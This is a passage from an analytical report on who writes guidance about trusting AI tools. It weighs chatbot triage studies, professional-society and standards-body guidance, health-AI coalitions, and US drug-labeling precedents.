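The re-test also has weaknesses. It gave the models no chance to continue the conversation, AI models graded the free answers, and only one doctor checked the rewritten messages. Each format also produced new answers, so the researchers can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. In the title of an earlier version of the paper, they blamed the format and "not model capability". Their first experiment had suggested that natural conversation restored the models' performance,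 but a second, more faithful one didn't support this. To their credit, the researchers dropped that conclusion, though anyone who cites the first version is still relying on it.

OpenAI has since replaced the product that Mount Sinai tested. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reported that the company's new free model missed fewer warning signs than older models did, and fewer than doctors who wrote their own answers. It also reported that the share of health answers flagged for a possible factual problem had fallen by 71 percent in two months. It didn't give the starting rate, so the fall could have been from 10 percent to 2.9 percent or from 1 percent to 0.29 percent. The Health feature that OpenAI opened to American adults in July also runs on newer models.

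The 52 percent figure is therefore out of date, but an improvement on average doesn't show that the asthma problem is gone. Repeating the 64 original prompts would take one person a few hours, and OpenAI could publish the answers.

### How to spot the limits of a test

Weilnhammer and colleagues reached a far more favorable result than Mount Sinai did. They gave 15 chatbots 112 psychiatric cases, and the chatbots under-triaged only 5.5 percent of the emergencies. Of the wrong answers, 97 percent recommended care that was too urgent. Both studies can be right, since they tested different illnesses and different models. But two people who had each read only one of the studies would give users opposite warnings.

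The main weaknesses of outside guidance are usually visible in the published text.

| Weakness | Where to look | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The version has gone | Test dates and model names | Two of the 15 chatbots in the psychiatric test were no longer available to the researchers by August |
| Artificial prompts | The appendix with the exact wording | An AI model wrote the patients' messages, with a median length of 564 words |
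| Small sample | The number of distinct cases, not of answers | The 415 answers about psychiatric emergencies came from 28 cases |
| Restricted testing | Phrases such as "via API" or "not available in our region" | Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested models but not ChatGPT Health |
| Advice too general to use | Whether it fits any other product equally well | "Always verify" |

The 5.5 percent figure is very uncertain, partly because there were few cases. The researchers give a range of 1.8 to 15.9 percent.

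A vendor's contract can restrict testing. OpenAI's consumer terms have prohibited people from extracting ChatGPT's output automatically, which makes a large test of the actual product slow. Five members of the Mount Sinai team collected the answers through the ordinary web page. Testing through a programming interface (an API) is much faster, but the results may not apply to the product, because vendors add their own instructions and safeguards to the product.

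A test with these limits can still lead to better advice than "always verify". A consumer group could have used Mount Sinai's results to write: "In January 2026, ChatGPT Health usually told people with a worsening asthma attack to wait a day or two. If your inhaler is giving only partial relief, get medical help now, whatever the chatbot says." The group would need to recheck the first sentence after every major update, but the second would remain sensible even if OpenAI had fixed the problem.

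### What the testers have to gain

Outside testers don't earn money when people trust a chatbot, but they gain from attention, and alarming results attract more of it. Mount Sinai's researchers first submitted their paper under the title "The jagged edge of ChatGPT Health: Under-triage in consumer-facing artificial intelligence". A referee objected that it generalized too much from one product, and the published title is neutral.

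No such referee checked the press release. According to the release, OpenAI reported within weeks of the launch that about 40 million people were using "the tool" every day. But Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), which appeared two days before the launch, gave that figure for ChatGPT as a whole. ChatGPT Health was open only to a small group at first, so the release greatly exaggerated how many people the findings affected.

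Nadkarni also says in the release that the product's suicide-crisis alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". In the study's grouping, the alert appeared in 17 percent of answers to people who had a method in mind, 24 percent for people with active suicidal thoughts but no method, and 6 percent for people with passive ones. That pattern is alarming, but it looks erratic rather than inverted. One scenario in the middle group is labeled "passive", and moving it to the passive group would bring the figures closer to Nadkarni's description. In their replies to the referees, the researchers called the alerts "unpredictably inconsistent", which fits the figures better.

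News reports added their own errors. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) says the product wrongly told 64.8 percent of people in lower-risk cases to seek immediate care. The product had told them to see a doctor when they could have stayed at home, and Healthcare Brew notes that it sent none of them to the emergency room. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* (2026) gives the under-triage rate as 48 percent in one sentence and 52 percent in another. Anyone who writes guidance from an outside test should work from the paper and its supplement.

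Testers can have financial interests too. Mount Sinai treats patients, develops its own medical AI and has an office that commercializes its inventions, and Nadkarni is its chief AI officer. But these interests are hard to see in the results. One of the study's criticisms was that ChatGPT Health sent too many healthy people to the doctor, even though such visits can bring hospitals business, and the press release says that people need not give up AI health tools.

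The psychiatric test has closer ties to the industry. Two of its authors work at Microsoft AI, and Microsoft paid for clinicians' ratings of the cases for its own product development. Microsoft offers a health chatbot, Copilot Health, but the 15 chatbots in the test all came from other companies. Two more authors list an affiliation with the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the study but, according to the paper, had no role in its design, analysis or writing. The paper discloses all of this. The ratings Microsoft paid for don't seem to have made the chatbots look better, since the share of missed emergencies was higher by the clinicians' judgment (8.1 percent) than by the researchers' original labels (5.5 percent). But the study doesn't show Copilot Health users how their own product performs.

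Consumer groups and broadcasters compete with chatbots for the same readers. Which? introduced its personal finance test as a way to find out whether chatbots were "ready to replace us", and it advertises its own money guidance on the same page for £49 a year. Barbara Massing, the head of DW, used the broadcasters' results to argue that publishers need proper attribution to keep producing good journalism. In both cases the organizations' own experts or journalists marked the answers. The competition gives them some reason to mark harshly, particularly on sourcing, because a broadcaster loses readers when the link is missing. Missing links also make it harder for readers to check claims.

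Openness is a better safeguard than good motives. Ramaswamy and colleagues released their prompts, the answers and the analysis code, and the journal published the referees' objections. This let critics discover that the 52 percent figure came from two conditions, and let Fraile Navarro and colleagues rerun the same scenarios. Nobody outside OpenAI can check its 71 percent figure in these ways.

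## Weigh guidance from professional societies and standards organizations

Professional societies and standards organizations rarely test AI products the way Mount Sinai did, but many people have to take notice of what they publish. A lawyer who ignores her bar association's advice may face a disciplinary hearing, and a company without a well-known certificate may lose a contract.

Members of a profession also know things that a vendor has to guess. The vendor of a contract-review tool may know how often its summaries leave out a clause, but a lawyer who handles mergers knows which missing clause could ruin the deal and how long it might be before anyone noticed. She also owes her client a duty of care, a legal obligation to do the work with reasonable skill, and she can't transfer that duty to the software.

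### Lawyers may check a sample

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest association of US lawyers, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. It applies the ABA's model rules of conduct, which the states adapt and enforce. Lawyers must keep clients' information confidential, review a tool's output, and understand the tool's abilities and limits well enough to use it competently.

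Under the ABA's opinion, how much lawyers must verify a tool's output depends on the tool and the task. In one example, a lawyer wants a tool to summarize a large number of long contracts. If she has already compared its summaries with a smaller set of the contracts and found them accurate, she doesn't necessarily have to read all the rest herself. A tool made for legal work may also need less checking, particularly if her experience with it has been good.

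The ABA's example is better guidance than "always verify" because it lets a lawyer check less after she has tested the tool. But the ABA doesn't say how many contracts she should read first, so she could follow the example in good faith after reading ten. Even if she checked 20 randomly chosen summaries and found no errors, she could be 95 percent confident only that the error rate is below about 14 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 error-free summaries.

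The opinion doesn't rate or recommend any product, so for now a lawyer has to find error rates elsewhere. It rests mainly on the rules of conduct and on reports of lawyers filing invented cases, though it also cites Magesh and colleagues' study of errors in legal research tools. The committee wrote that it expected to update its advice when particular tools raised new questions, and that it expected state bars to do the same.

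### Radiologists must be able to work without the tool

The American College of Radiology (ACR) has more than 40,000 members. In 2026 its council approved the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which deals with AI in far more detail. The ACR wrote it with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM).

Each practice should set up a group to choose, test and monitor its AI models. The group should agree on what performance would be acceptable before local experts test a model on the practice's own data. Doctors should know how a patient's age, the make of scanner and the prevalence of a disease can affect the results. The practice should record which version of a model it is using, and manufacturers should warn customers before installing a new one.

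The strictest recommendation comes from the American College of Radiology, which says that only people who can judge whether an AI's output is right should use it. The College defines a qualified user as a licensed practitioner who can interpret the images without the AI's help.

The ACR doesn't endorse any AI model in the text, though it mentions its own registry, Assess-AI, as a way to monitor one. The text reads as an expert consensus and cites little evidence that practices that follow it make fewer mistakes. The ACR reviews such texts at least every five years, which is a long time for advice about generative AI. It says the document is not a legal standard of care, although courts have sometimes treated medical societies' guidelines as useful evidence of one.

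The registry could be more useful than the written advice because it collects results from real patients. Christoph Wald, who chairs the ACR's informatics commission, told Radiology Business (*American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI*) that the college had increasingly realized that AI may perform differently in a practice than in testing before sale. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can change the results. A vendor usually can't detect this unless its customers share their data.

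The Assess-AI registry compares the AI's output with the radiologist's report on the same scan. According to the American College of Radiology (2026), a language model extracts the finding from the report, and the hospital can then investigate cases where it differs from the AI's output. The registry covers 12 uses, including detecting bleeding in the brain and collapsed lungs.

An AI's agreement with radiologists can overstate its accuracy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have bleeding in the brain. The AI finds 90 of them, and the radiologists report those 90 and six of the ten that the AI missed. The registry will count 96 cases, of which the AI found 90, so the AI's sensitivity will appear to be 94 percent instead of 90. The four patients whom both missed will count as agreement. The overstatement grows if radiologists see the AI's result first and let it sway them. The registry is therefore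 more useful for detecting that a tool has got worse than for measuring how good it is.

The American College of Radiology (ACR) says participating hospitals can see their own results and compare them with national benchmarks and similar facilities. A hospital outside the registry, or a patient, gets much less from it. Early participation was also low. Radiology Business reported in *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* that four health systems were fully connected and dozens more were preparing to join. If the ACR published error rates for each product and version, vendors and outside testers could not easily match its guidance on trust. But hospitals and vendors might be less willing to take part if bad results could embarrass them.

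### Psychologists address the public

The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) addresses patients as well as the association's members. It tells the public not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy, but says they may be suitable alongside professional treatment. It also says psychologists should ask patients whether they use chatbots and go over the advice the chatbots gave. As an example of suitable use, it says someone with social anxiety could practice introductions with a chatbot, as long as they then try them on people.

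Unlike the other two societies, the APA names products, while stating that it isn't endorsing them. It says that little or no evidence supports using general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Character.AI for mental health. It gives Woebot as an example of a wellness app based on evidence and expert input, but Woebot's maker shut the app down in June 2025, five months before the advisory came out. Naming products makes advice easier to use, but someone has to keep the names current.

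*APA Health Advisory Warns Against Generative AI Chatbots for Mental Health Care*, from the University of Minnesota, says an expert working group prepared the American Psychological Association's advisory. The group relied on published research and didn't test the products. It found studies linking purpose-built apps to lower self-reported stress, depression and anxiety, but few large, high-quality trials. The association acknowledges that the methods used so far to study general chatbots don't allow strong conclusions.

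This supports caution, but it doesn't show that people who use a chatbot do worse than they would without one. The APA explains that many people turn to chatbots because they can't find or afford a therapist. For them, the alternative may be no help at all, and advice to see a professional is much less useful.

The APA later added a practical guide. eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health* reports that the guide describes AI as useful for organizing thoughts, exploring coping strategies and preparing for appointments, but not as a replacement for a licensed professional. This is an improvement because it names tasks that people can use a chatbot for. Adding a guide also lets a society respond to a product that changes quickly without rewriting its whole position.

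### When a product needs its own guidance

British clinicians have also said they want this kind of guidance from their profession. *Understanding Healthcare Workers' Confidence in AI* (Health Education England and the NHS AI Lab, 2022) drew on interviews with more than 50 people in health care, regulation, industry and research. Clinicians looked to the Royal Colleges, which set standards for medical specialties, and to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises Britain's National Health Service (NHS) on treatments. But the clinicians warned that individual technologies might need their own guidance.

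The study recorded whom clinicians expected to trust, but it did not test whether the resulting guidance would improve their decisions, and it predates ChatGPT. The warning was still a good one, because a radiologist can follow every general principle in the ACR's text without knowing whether a particular tool is bad at finding fractures in children.

NICE has shown that an independent body can be more specific. In January 2025 it recommended four named AI products to help clinicians find fractures on X-rays in urgent care while the NHS gathered more evidence. It reviewed the evidence for the products available for that one task and left the final reading to a clinician. Few professional societies have the staff to do this for every product their members use. NICE also depends on public money rather than members' fees, so it has less reason to worry about how AI affects any one profession's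 income.

### When checking also protects fees

Advice that a professional must check an AI product's output protects clients from errors, but it also guarantees work for the professional. This conflict of interest is clearest when the client pays by the hour.

Suppose a lawyer charges $300 an hour and takes ten minutes to check a summary, which costs the client $50. Checking catches 80 percent of errors, and an error that gets through costs the client $1,000. If the tool makes errors in 2 percent of summaries, the check prevents an average loss of $16. By the checking rule, the client would be better off without the check. But the $50 is income for the lawyer, and checking also reduces her risk of a malpractice suit. She can sincerely believe that checking is always right and never notice that the client is paying more than the check is worth.

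The example considers only the client. If the summary goes to court, an error could also harm the other side and waste the judge's time, so a professional rule may rightly require more checking than the client would choose to pay for.

The ABA does rather well on this question. Opinion 512 tells lawyers who bill by the hour to charge only for the time they spend. If a lawyer takes 15 minutes to give a tool the facts for a pleading, she may bill for those minutes and for reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved her. Together with the contracts example, this shows that the ABA gave its members advice that can reduce their income.

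The ACR's definition of a qualified user is harder to judge. A doctor who can't read a scan may not notice that the AI has misread it, so the rule could prevent serious harm. It also requires someone with a radiologist's skills for every scan, whatever the AI's error rate. In a rural hospital with no radiologist on duty at night, the choice may be between an emergency doctor using AI and one guessing. The ACR doesn't give an error rate at which it would relax the rule.

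There is some evidence that a panel's membership affects the medical guidelines it writes. *Author's Specialty and Conflicts of Interest Contribute to Conflicting Guidelines for Screening Mammography* (Norris et al., 2012) compared 12 guidelines on breast X-rays for women in their forties. Five of the eight that recommended routine screening had a radiologist among their authors, and none of the other four did. Twelve guidelines are too few to settle the matter, and panels that already favored screening may have been more likely to invite radiologists. But we would expect this pattern if people tend to believe in the value of their own work.

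Researchers have studied payments from drug companies much more. *Relationships Between Authors of Clinical Practice Guidelines and the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Choudhry, Stelfox and Detsky, 2002) reports a survey of the writers of 44 guidelines. Of the 100 who replied, 87 had some tie to the industry. Only 7 percent thought their own ties had influenced their recommendations, but 19 percent thought their co-authors' ties had. These two percentages can't both be accurate for the same group, and both could be wrong.

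The effect of these ties on the advice is less certain. In a systematic review for the BMJ, Nejstgaard and colleagues (2020) found that guidelines whose authors had financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely as others to favor the drug or device in question. The uncertainty range was 0.93 to 1.69, so the result is compatible with no effect. One reason to manage these conflicts is that nobody can tell from the finished text whether they affected it.

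*Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (US Institute of Medicine, 2011) recommends that panel members declare their interests before they join, that people with conflicts be a minority of the panel, that the chair have no conflicts, and that the guideline's funders have no say in it. The interests to declare include services that provide a substantial part of a clinician's income, so they cover a radiologist's fees for reading scans as well as payments from a vendor.

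Few societies could write AI guidance alone if they took that last point seriously. A panel of radiologists deciding whether a radiologist must check every scan would consist almost entirely of people with a conflict of interest. It would need emergency doctors, patients and statisticians, with radiologists as a minority or as non-voting advisers. The ACR asks hospitals to keep a model's developer out of decisions about that model, and to keep the doctor who requested it out of the deciding group, but it has no similar rule for people who could lose work to the model. AuntMinnie's *ACR issues draft of AI practice parameters, technical standards* (2025) reported that the college particularly encouraged members of the two societies to comment on its draft.

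### How a standard comes about

Standards organizations bring together groups with competing interests and have them vote. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop AI standards through a joint committee of national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute and Britain's BSI.

A standard begins as a proposal, which goes ahead if enough countries support it and offer experts. National bodies nominate the experts, whose employers usually pay for their time. A working group of these experts writes a draft. The committee comments on the draft, often for several rounds, before the national bodies vote on it. Each participating country has one vote. At the main ballot, the draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favor and no more than a quarter of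 all votes are against. The process often takes about three years.

Countries vote on the text of a standard, which stops any one company from deciding it, but most of the wording is written before the vote. Someone who wants a standard to require error rates by task has to be in the working group, possibly for years.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the best-known AI standard. It sets requirements for an organization's management system, meaning its policies and procedures for developing or using AI. The organization has to assess risks, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor can then certify the organization.

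One of the standard's controls comes close to trust guidance. It calls for an organization to determine what information users need and provide it, and the accompanying advice suggests including accuracy, limitations and when to override the system. But the standard doesn't set a measure of accuracy or a minimum level, and an organization can leave out a control if it justifies the omission. Two vendors could both be certified even if one's product made errors in 2 percent of its answers and the other's in 20 percent. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. A customer could reasonably infer from it that Anthropic has a process for managing AI risks, but couldn't use it to tell which of the chatbot's answers to check.

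The European standards for the AI Act may come closer to what users need. The European Commission asked the standards organizations CEN and CENELEC to write standards on topics including risk management, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. The request covers how vendors declare their systems' accuracy and the measures they use. Once the Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's official journal, a vendor that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. A good accuracy standard could therefore limit a vendor's freedom to choose a flattering measure for the instructions that Article 13 requires.

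The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, and their lateness was one reason the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered vendors' quality management, which is again about how a company works. Even the accuracy standards will mostly cover how vendors should measure and report accuracy, and they can't settle how many wrongly refused loans a bank should tolerate.

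The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls on organizations to document the limits of what a system knows and how people should use and oversee its output. In 2025 NIST began writing "zero drafts", early texts that it opens to public comment and then offers to standards organizations. One of the first topics was documentation of AI models and datasets. If a standard results, a hospital could compare two products more easily because both vendors would have to answer the same questions, but somebody would still have to turn the answers into advice for nurses.

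### Who sits on the committees

In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55 percent of the European committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. It argued that the EU had handed questions about fundamental rights to a private process in which large technology firms can afford to send several people.

Industry's share of the seats is informative, but it doesn't measure influence. Industry's influence could be smaller than its share because national bodies vote, not individual experts, and because companies don't all want the same thing. A bank that buys AI, for example, would benefit from strict reporting rules that its supplier would rather avoid. Industry's influence could also be greater than its share, because a few people who attend every meeting can shape a draft more than many who only comment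 at the end.

The usual argument for excluding outsiders from writing a standard is that they lack the expertise, which is a good argument for some questions in the standard but not all. Someone who has never tested a model will struggle to write a workable method for measuring its errors, and a bad method could be worse than none. But a patients' group may know better than an engineer which errors do the most harm and whether anyone will understand the instructions.

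Some groups lack expertise partly because they lack money. A company can treat an engineer's travel and hundreds of hours of meetings as a business expense, while a charity has to take the money from something else. The EU already pays for organizations that represent consumers, workers and small businesses to take part in standards work. They can comment and send experts, but they can't vote on the final text. Giving these organizations technical staff would answer the objection about expertise more directly than adding a few unpaid seats.

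### The Coalition for Health AI

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) tried to combine the two approaches by bringing clinicians and technology companies into one organization. It has more than 3,000 members, including health systems, startups, professional societies and patient groups, according to *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* in Becker's Hospital Review.

CHAI's first big idea would have produced something close to guidance on when to trust AI products. In late 2023 its leaders proposed a national network of labs, later put at about 30, to test AI products before hospitals used them. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* describes what followed. In October 2024, members were still discussing who would pay for the tests and how the labs would disclose conflicts of interest, while CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, was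 telling reporters that two labs would be running by the end of the year. CHAI dropped the plan in early 2025 without announcing it. Anderson now calls the labs a misstep and says that doctors and nurses turned out to want help monitoring the tools they already had.

Startups complained early on that large companies and hospitals would set CHAI's terms. Anderson replied that they should join if they wanted a say (Reader, 2024). In October 2025, Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the US health department, warned that CHAI could become a "cartel". According to Gizmodo, he said industry officials had told him startups felt they needed to be members. Microsoft and Amazon left the coalition after the administration's attacks.

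KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won't Squeeze Out The Startups* (2025) reports CHAI's reply that it has no regulatory power and that its members include startups and smaller providers. CHAI does lack regulatory power, but a private body can still act as a gatekeeper if enough hospitals refuse to buy products without its approval. Some of the critics had interests too. The venture capital firm a16z, which opposed CHAI's leadership as too close to the big technology companies, invests in health startups.

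Fierce Healthcare obtained an agreement in which founding health systems pledged $1.25 million to CHAI, and one startup said that some companies share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. An organization that earns more when a company sells more should not judge that company's products. CHAI had also vetted a group of companies that help hospitals manage AI, but one of them said that in February 2026 CHAI told the companies to stop calling themselves certified by CHAI.

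### Guidance for hospitals with no product tests

CHAI's main text is the guidance it wrote with the Joint Commission, the principal accreditor of US hospitals. In announcing the partnership, the Joint Commission (2025) said the two aimed to reach more than 80 percent of the country's healthcare organizations and programs.

The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, from September 2025, covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, incident reporting, bias and training. It recommends that hospitals ask vendors how they tested a tool, which biases they looked for and whether they will tune or validate it on data like the hospital's own. It also recommends that hospitals check tools more often when they influence clinical decisions than when they handle paperwork, and report safety problems confidentially to an independent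 organization that can spot patterns.

The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) state that their guidance is not meant to validate the effectiveness of AI tools. They recommend CHAI's "model card", a form on which the vendor describes its product. According to CHAI's slides, vendors share as much as they can without compromising their intellectual property. The form makes products easier to compare, but the vendor still supplies the facts and decides what is too sensitive to share.

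Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, call the guidance an important framework but doubt that many hospitals can follow it. Nearly two thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. They cite research finding that 61 percent of hospitals using AI had checked its accuracy locally, and 44 percent had used their own data to check for bias. A small hospital is more likely to buy a finished product and trust the vendor's assurances.

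They also object that it is wasteful for thousands of hospitals to each test the same products. A state agency licenses doctors, so each hospital doesn't have to examine them from scratch. Hospitals would still need some local testing, because prevalence and equipment differ between hospitals. But one laboratory could measure a product's sensitivity on a large, varied set of patients, and each hospital could then do a much smaller check. Palmieri and colleagues recognize that CHAI's abandoned labs would have helped with this, but they also acknowledge the worry that an industry-heavy coalition could entrench the dominant vendors.

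That worry is much stronger for the labs than for the written guidance. A lab that fails a startup's product could ruin the company, so it matters who owns the lab. Advice to ask every vendor for its test results hardly favors the big ones, although a large company can fill in forms more cheaply. If somebody revives the labs, Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* offers a good start. It proposes that professional associations for people who assess AI publish ethical standards, vet applicants, investigate complaints and remove members when appropriate. A hospital might add a rule that no lab should share revenue with a company whose products it tests.

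In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this work. The commission's leaders told Olsen (2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*) that they had designed it for small rural clinics as well as major health systems. Hughes (2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*) reported in August that Hackensack Meridian Health was the first health system to earn it.

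The Joint Commission's AI certification applies to the hospital. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* notes that it does not validate individual AI products, and the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) adds that it does not evaluate which uses are appropriate. A patient who sees the certificate can reasonably conclude that the hospital has people whose job is to ask whether the software works, but she could easily assume, wrongly, that it means someone has tested the software reading her scan.

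Some smaller projects are designed to test products. In May 2025 CHAI announced a partnership with the company BeeKeeper AI, which planned to run different vendors' heart failure algorithms on patient records from two medical schools without exposing the records. Fierce Healthcare also reports that the American Heart Association is building a lab with the company Dandelion Health to validate AI that predicts heart disease and related conditions. A hospital choosing heart failure software would learn more from one such published comparison than from any of the certificates, as long as the lab disclosed which versions it tested, on which patients, and who paid.

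## Learn from drug labels, which manufacturers draft and regulators approve

Before a company can sell a new prescription drug in the United States, it must test the drug on patients, write a label based on the results, and get the FDA to accept the wording. Drug labels are the best-known case of a vendor writing guidance that a regulator must approve, and several researchers have proposed something similar for AI. The system is also old enough that its faults are well known.

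### How a label comes about

A drug's label, in this sense, is a document of many pages called the prescribing information, not the sticker on the bottle. Its main readers are doctors and pharmacists. Regulations specify its headings, which include the approved uses, doses, warnings, side effects and contraindications (when a patient should not take the drug).

Suppose a company has developed a migraine drug. It runs trials, usually comparing patients who take the drug with patients who take a placebo, and sends the FDA the results with a draft label. The FDA's doctors and statisticians can reanalyze the individual patient data, and they ask for changes to the draft. If the trials enrolled nobody over 75, the FDA can insist that the company state this on the label. If the company wants to call the drug fast-acting, it has to cite a trial that measured how fast the drug acted. The two sides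 exchange drafts until they agree.

The FDA has the stronger position in this negotiation. Under the law described in FDA's *Medication Guides* (2023), the agency approves a new drug only if it is safe and effective under the conditions set out in its label, so a company that rejects the FDA's wording cannot sell the drug. METR had no such power over Anthropic, which could release its models without METR's consent.

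### Who has to change the label

A drug's label may need to change after approval, because trials are too small to find every harm. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 74 percent chance of including nobody who suffers it. Manufacturers must therefore collect reports of harm after the drug goes on sale and pass them to the FDA.

A manufacturer with new evidence of a danger can strengthen its warning at once, and the FDA reviews the change afterwards. It needs approval before it can soften a warning or add a use. This is a sensible way to treat an author with a conflict of interest, since the changes most likely to increase sales have to wait.

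In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court heard a case about a manufacturer that had not strengthened its warning. Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, went to a clinic with a migraine and received a quick injection of Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The approved label warned that injection into an artery could cause gangrene. But despite at least 20 earlier amputations, it didn't tell clinicians to use a slow drip instead, which would have almost eliminated the risk.

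Wyeth argued that it could not be liable for a label the FDA had approved. The Court disagreed, six to three, and held that the manufacturer is responsible for its label at all times. It observed that manufacturers have better access to information about their drugs than the FDA does. The FDA had not reviewed this label attentively. Wyeth sent it a revised warning about arteries in 1988, and in 1996 the FDA told the company to keep the existing wording, without addressing that draft. The trial court found that neither Wyeth nor the FDA had given more than passing attention to the choice between a quick injection and a drip.

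Wyeth could have escaped liability with clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning. Without such evidence, a manufacturer remains responsible for its label even after the FDA approves it. If the same principle applied to AI, a vendor could not defend its guidance by citing a regulator's approval if it had since learned that its chatbot misjudged asthma attacks.

In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito objected that juries see the patient a drug injured but not the patients it helped, so they are badly placed to redo the FDA's weighing of risks and benefits. Labels do carry too many warnings. *A Quantitative Analysis of Adverse Events and "Overwarning" in Drug Labeling* (Duke, Friedlin and Ryan, 2011) reports an average of about 70 side effects per label, more than a doctor can discuss with a patient. Lawsuits are probably only part of the reason, and a regulator's approval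 has not kept the lists short.

Until 2007, the FDA had little power over a drug's label once the drug was on sale. It could threaten to withdraw the drug, but that was too drastic for most disputes over wording. In February 2001, an FDA advisory committee discussed evidence linking the painkiller Vioxx to heart attacks, but the label did not change until April 2002. A 2007 law lets the FDA order safety changes to labels. The company has 30 days to propose new wording or object, and discussions can take another 30. The FDA then has 15 days to issue an order, and the company has 15 days to comply. A contested change can take about three months, or longer if the FDA extends the discussions.

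On November 9, FDA (2026) required the makers of all GLP-1 drugs, which include Ozempic and Wegovy, to add a warning about a possible increased risk of a rare eye condition that can cause permanent vision loss. Ozempic had been on the market since 2017. Because the requirement covers the whole class, no company has to worry that its product will look more dangerous than a rival's.

The system has a gap for generic drugs. Gladys Mensing took a generic version of the stomach drug metoclopramide for several years and developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe movement disorder. She sued the manufacturer for failing to warn her adequately. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against her because federal law requires a generic's label to match the brand-name label, so the manufacturer could not have strengthened its warning alone. The majority admitted that this made little sense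 from Mensing's point of view, since she could have sued if her pharmacist had given her the brand-name drug.

About nine in ten American prescriptions are for generics, so the company that sells a pill usually can't improve its warning. The FDA proposed letting generic manufacturers do so in 2013 but withdrew the proposal in 2018. A similar problem could arise in AI, where many companies sell chatbots built on another company's model. If the law made them repeat the model maker's guidance word for word, they couldn't warn about a fault that their own customers discovered.

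### How private publishers came to write the leaflets

Patients need a shorter text than doctors do, and the United States has tried two ways of producing one. The FDA began requiring a patient leaflet with oral contraceptives in 1970 and with estrogen drugs in 1977. The manufacturer writes these leaflets, called patient package inserts, and the FDA approves them. In 1979 the FDA proposed requiring leaflets for most prescription drugs. Its final rule in 1980 covered only a limited number of additional drugs, and the agency revoked that rule in 1982, under the Reagan administration.

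The FDA made another proposal in 1995, but a 1996 law left most leaflets to the private sector. The law called for useful leaflets to accompany 75 percent of new prescriptions by 2000 and 95 percent by 2006. As long as the private sector met these goals, the FDA could not impose a uniform content or format. Private publishers wrote the leaflets without consulting the drugs' manufacturers or getting FDA approval, and sold them to pharmacies.

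The FDA kept control of the leaflets for the riskiest drugs. Under a 1998 rule, manufacturers write these leaflets, called Medication Guides, for drugs that pose a serious public health concern, and the FDA approves them. The agency expected to need no more than five to ten a year, but by 2023 there were more than 550.

Three studies for the FDA checked the quality of the private leaflets. In each, trained shoppers posing as patients filled new prescriptions, and the researchers had the leaflets assessed against criteria such as accuracy, neutrality and legibility.

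| | 1999 | 2001 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacies | 306 in 8 states | 384 in 44 states | 365 in 41 states |
| Prescriptions that came with a leaflet | 87% of 918 | 89% of 1,367 | 94% |
| Quality | 19% of prescriptions came with acceptable information about contraindications | Fewer than 10% of leaflets met the criteria on contraindications, precautions and avoiding harm | About 70% of leaflets met the minimum criteria for usefulness |

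The goal for 2006 was that 95 percent of new prescriptions would come with a useful leaflet. In 2008, 94 percent came with a leaflet and about 70 percent of those leaflets were useful, so roughly 66 percent of new prescriptions met the standard. That count is generous, because most leaflets did not satisfy the FDA's 2006 recommendations, and only half contained specific information about what patients should monitor and what to do about side effects. The 2008 researchers also used those recommendations in their assessment, so the figures in the last row don't measure how much the leaflets improved.

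### The proposal for a single page

In 2023 the FDA proposed to replace the inserts and Medication Guides with one page of "Patient Medication Information" for nearly every prescription drug that outpatients take. The manufacturer would write the page under four headings: what the drug is, important safety information, common side effects, and directions for use. The FDA would approve it and publish it in a free online database. Manufacturers of generics would mostly copy the brand's page. If the brand had left the market without one, the FDA would write a template for the generics to follow.

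The FDA estimated that the pages would cost about $23 million a year and bring benefits of about $188 million a year, mainly because patients would spend less time searching for information. But its estimates of the benefits ranged from $15 million to $508 million a year, and the low end is less than the estimated cost.

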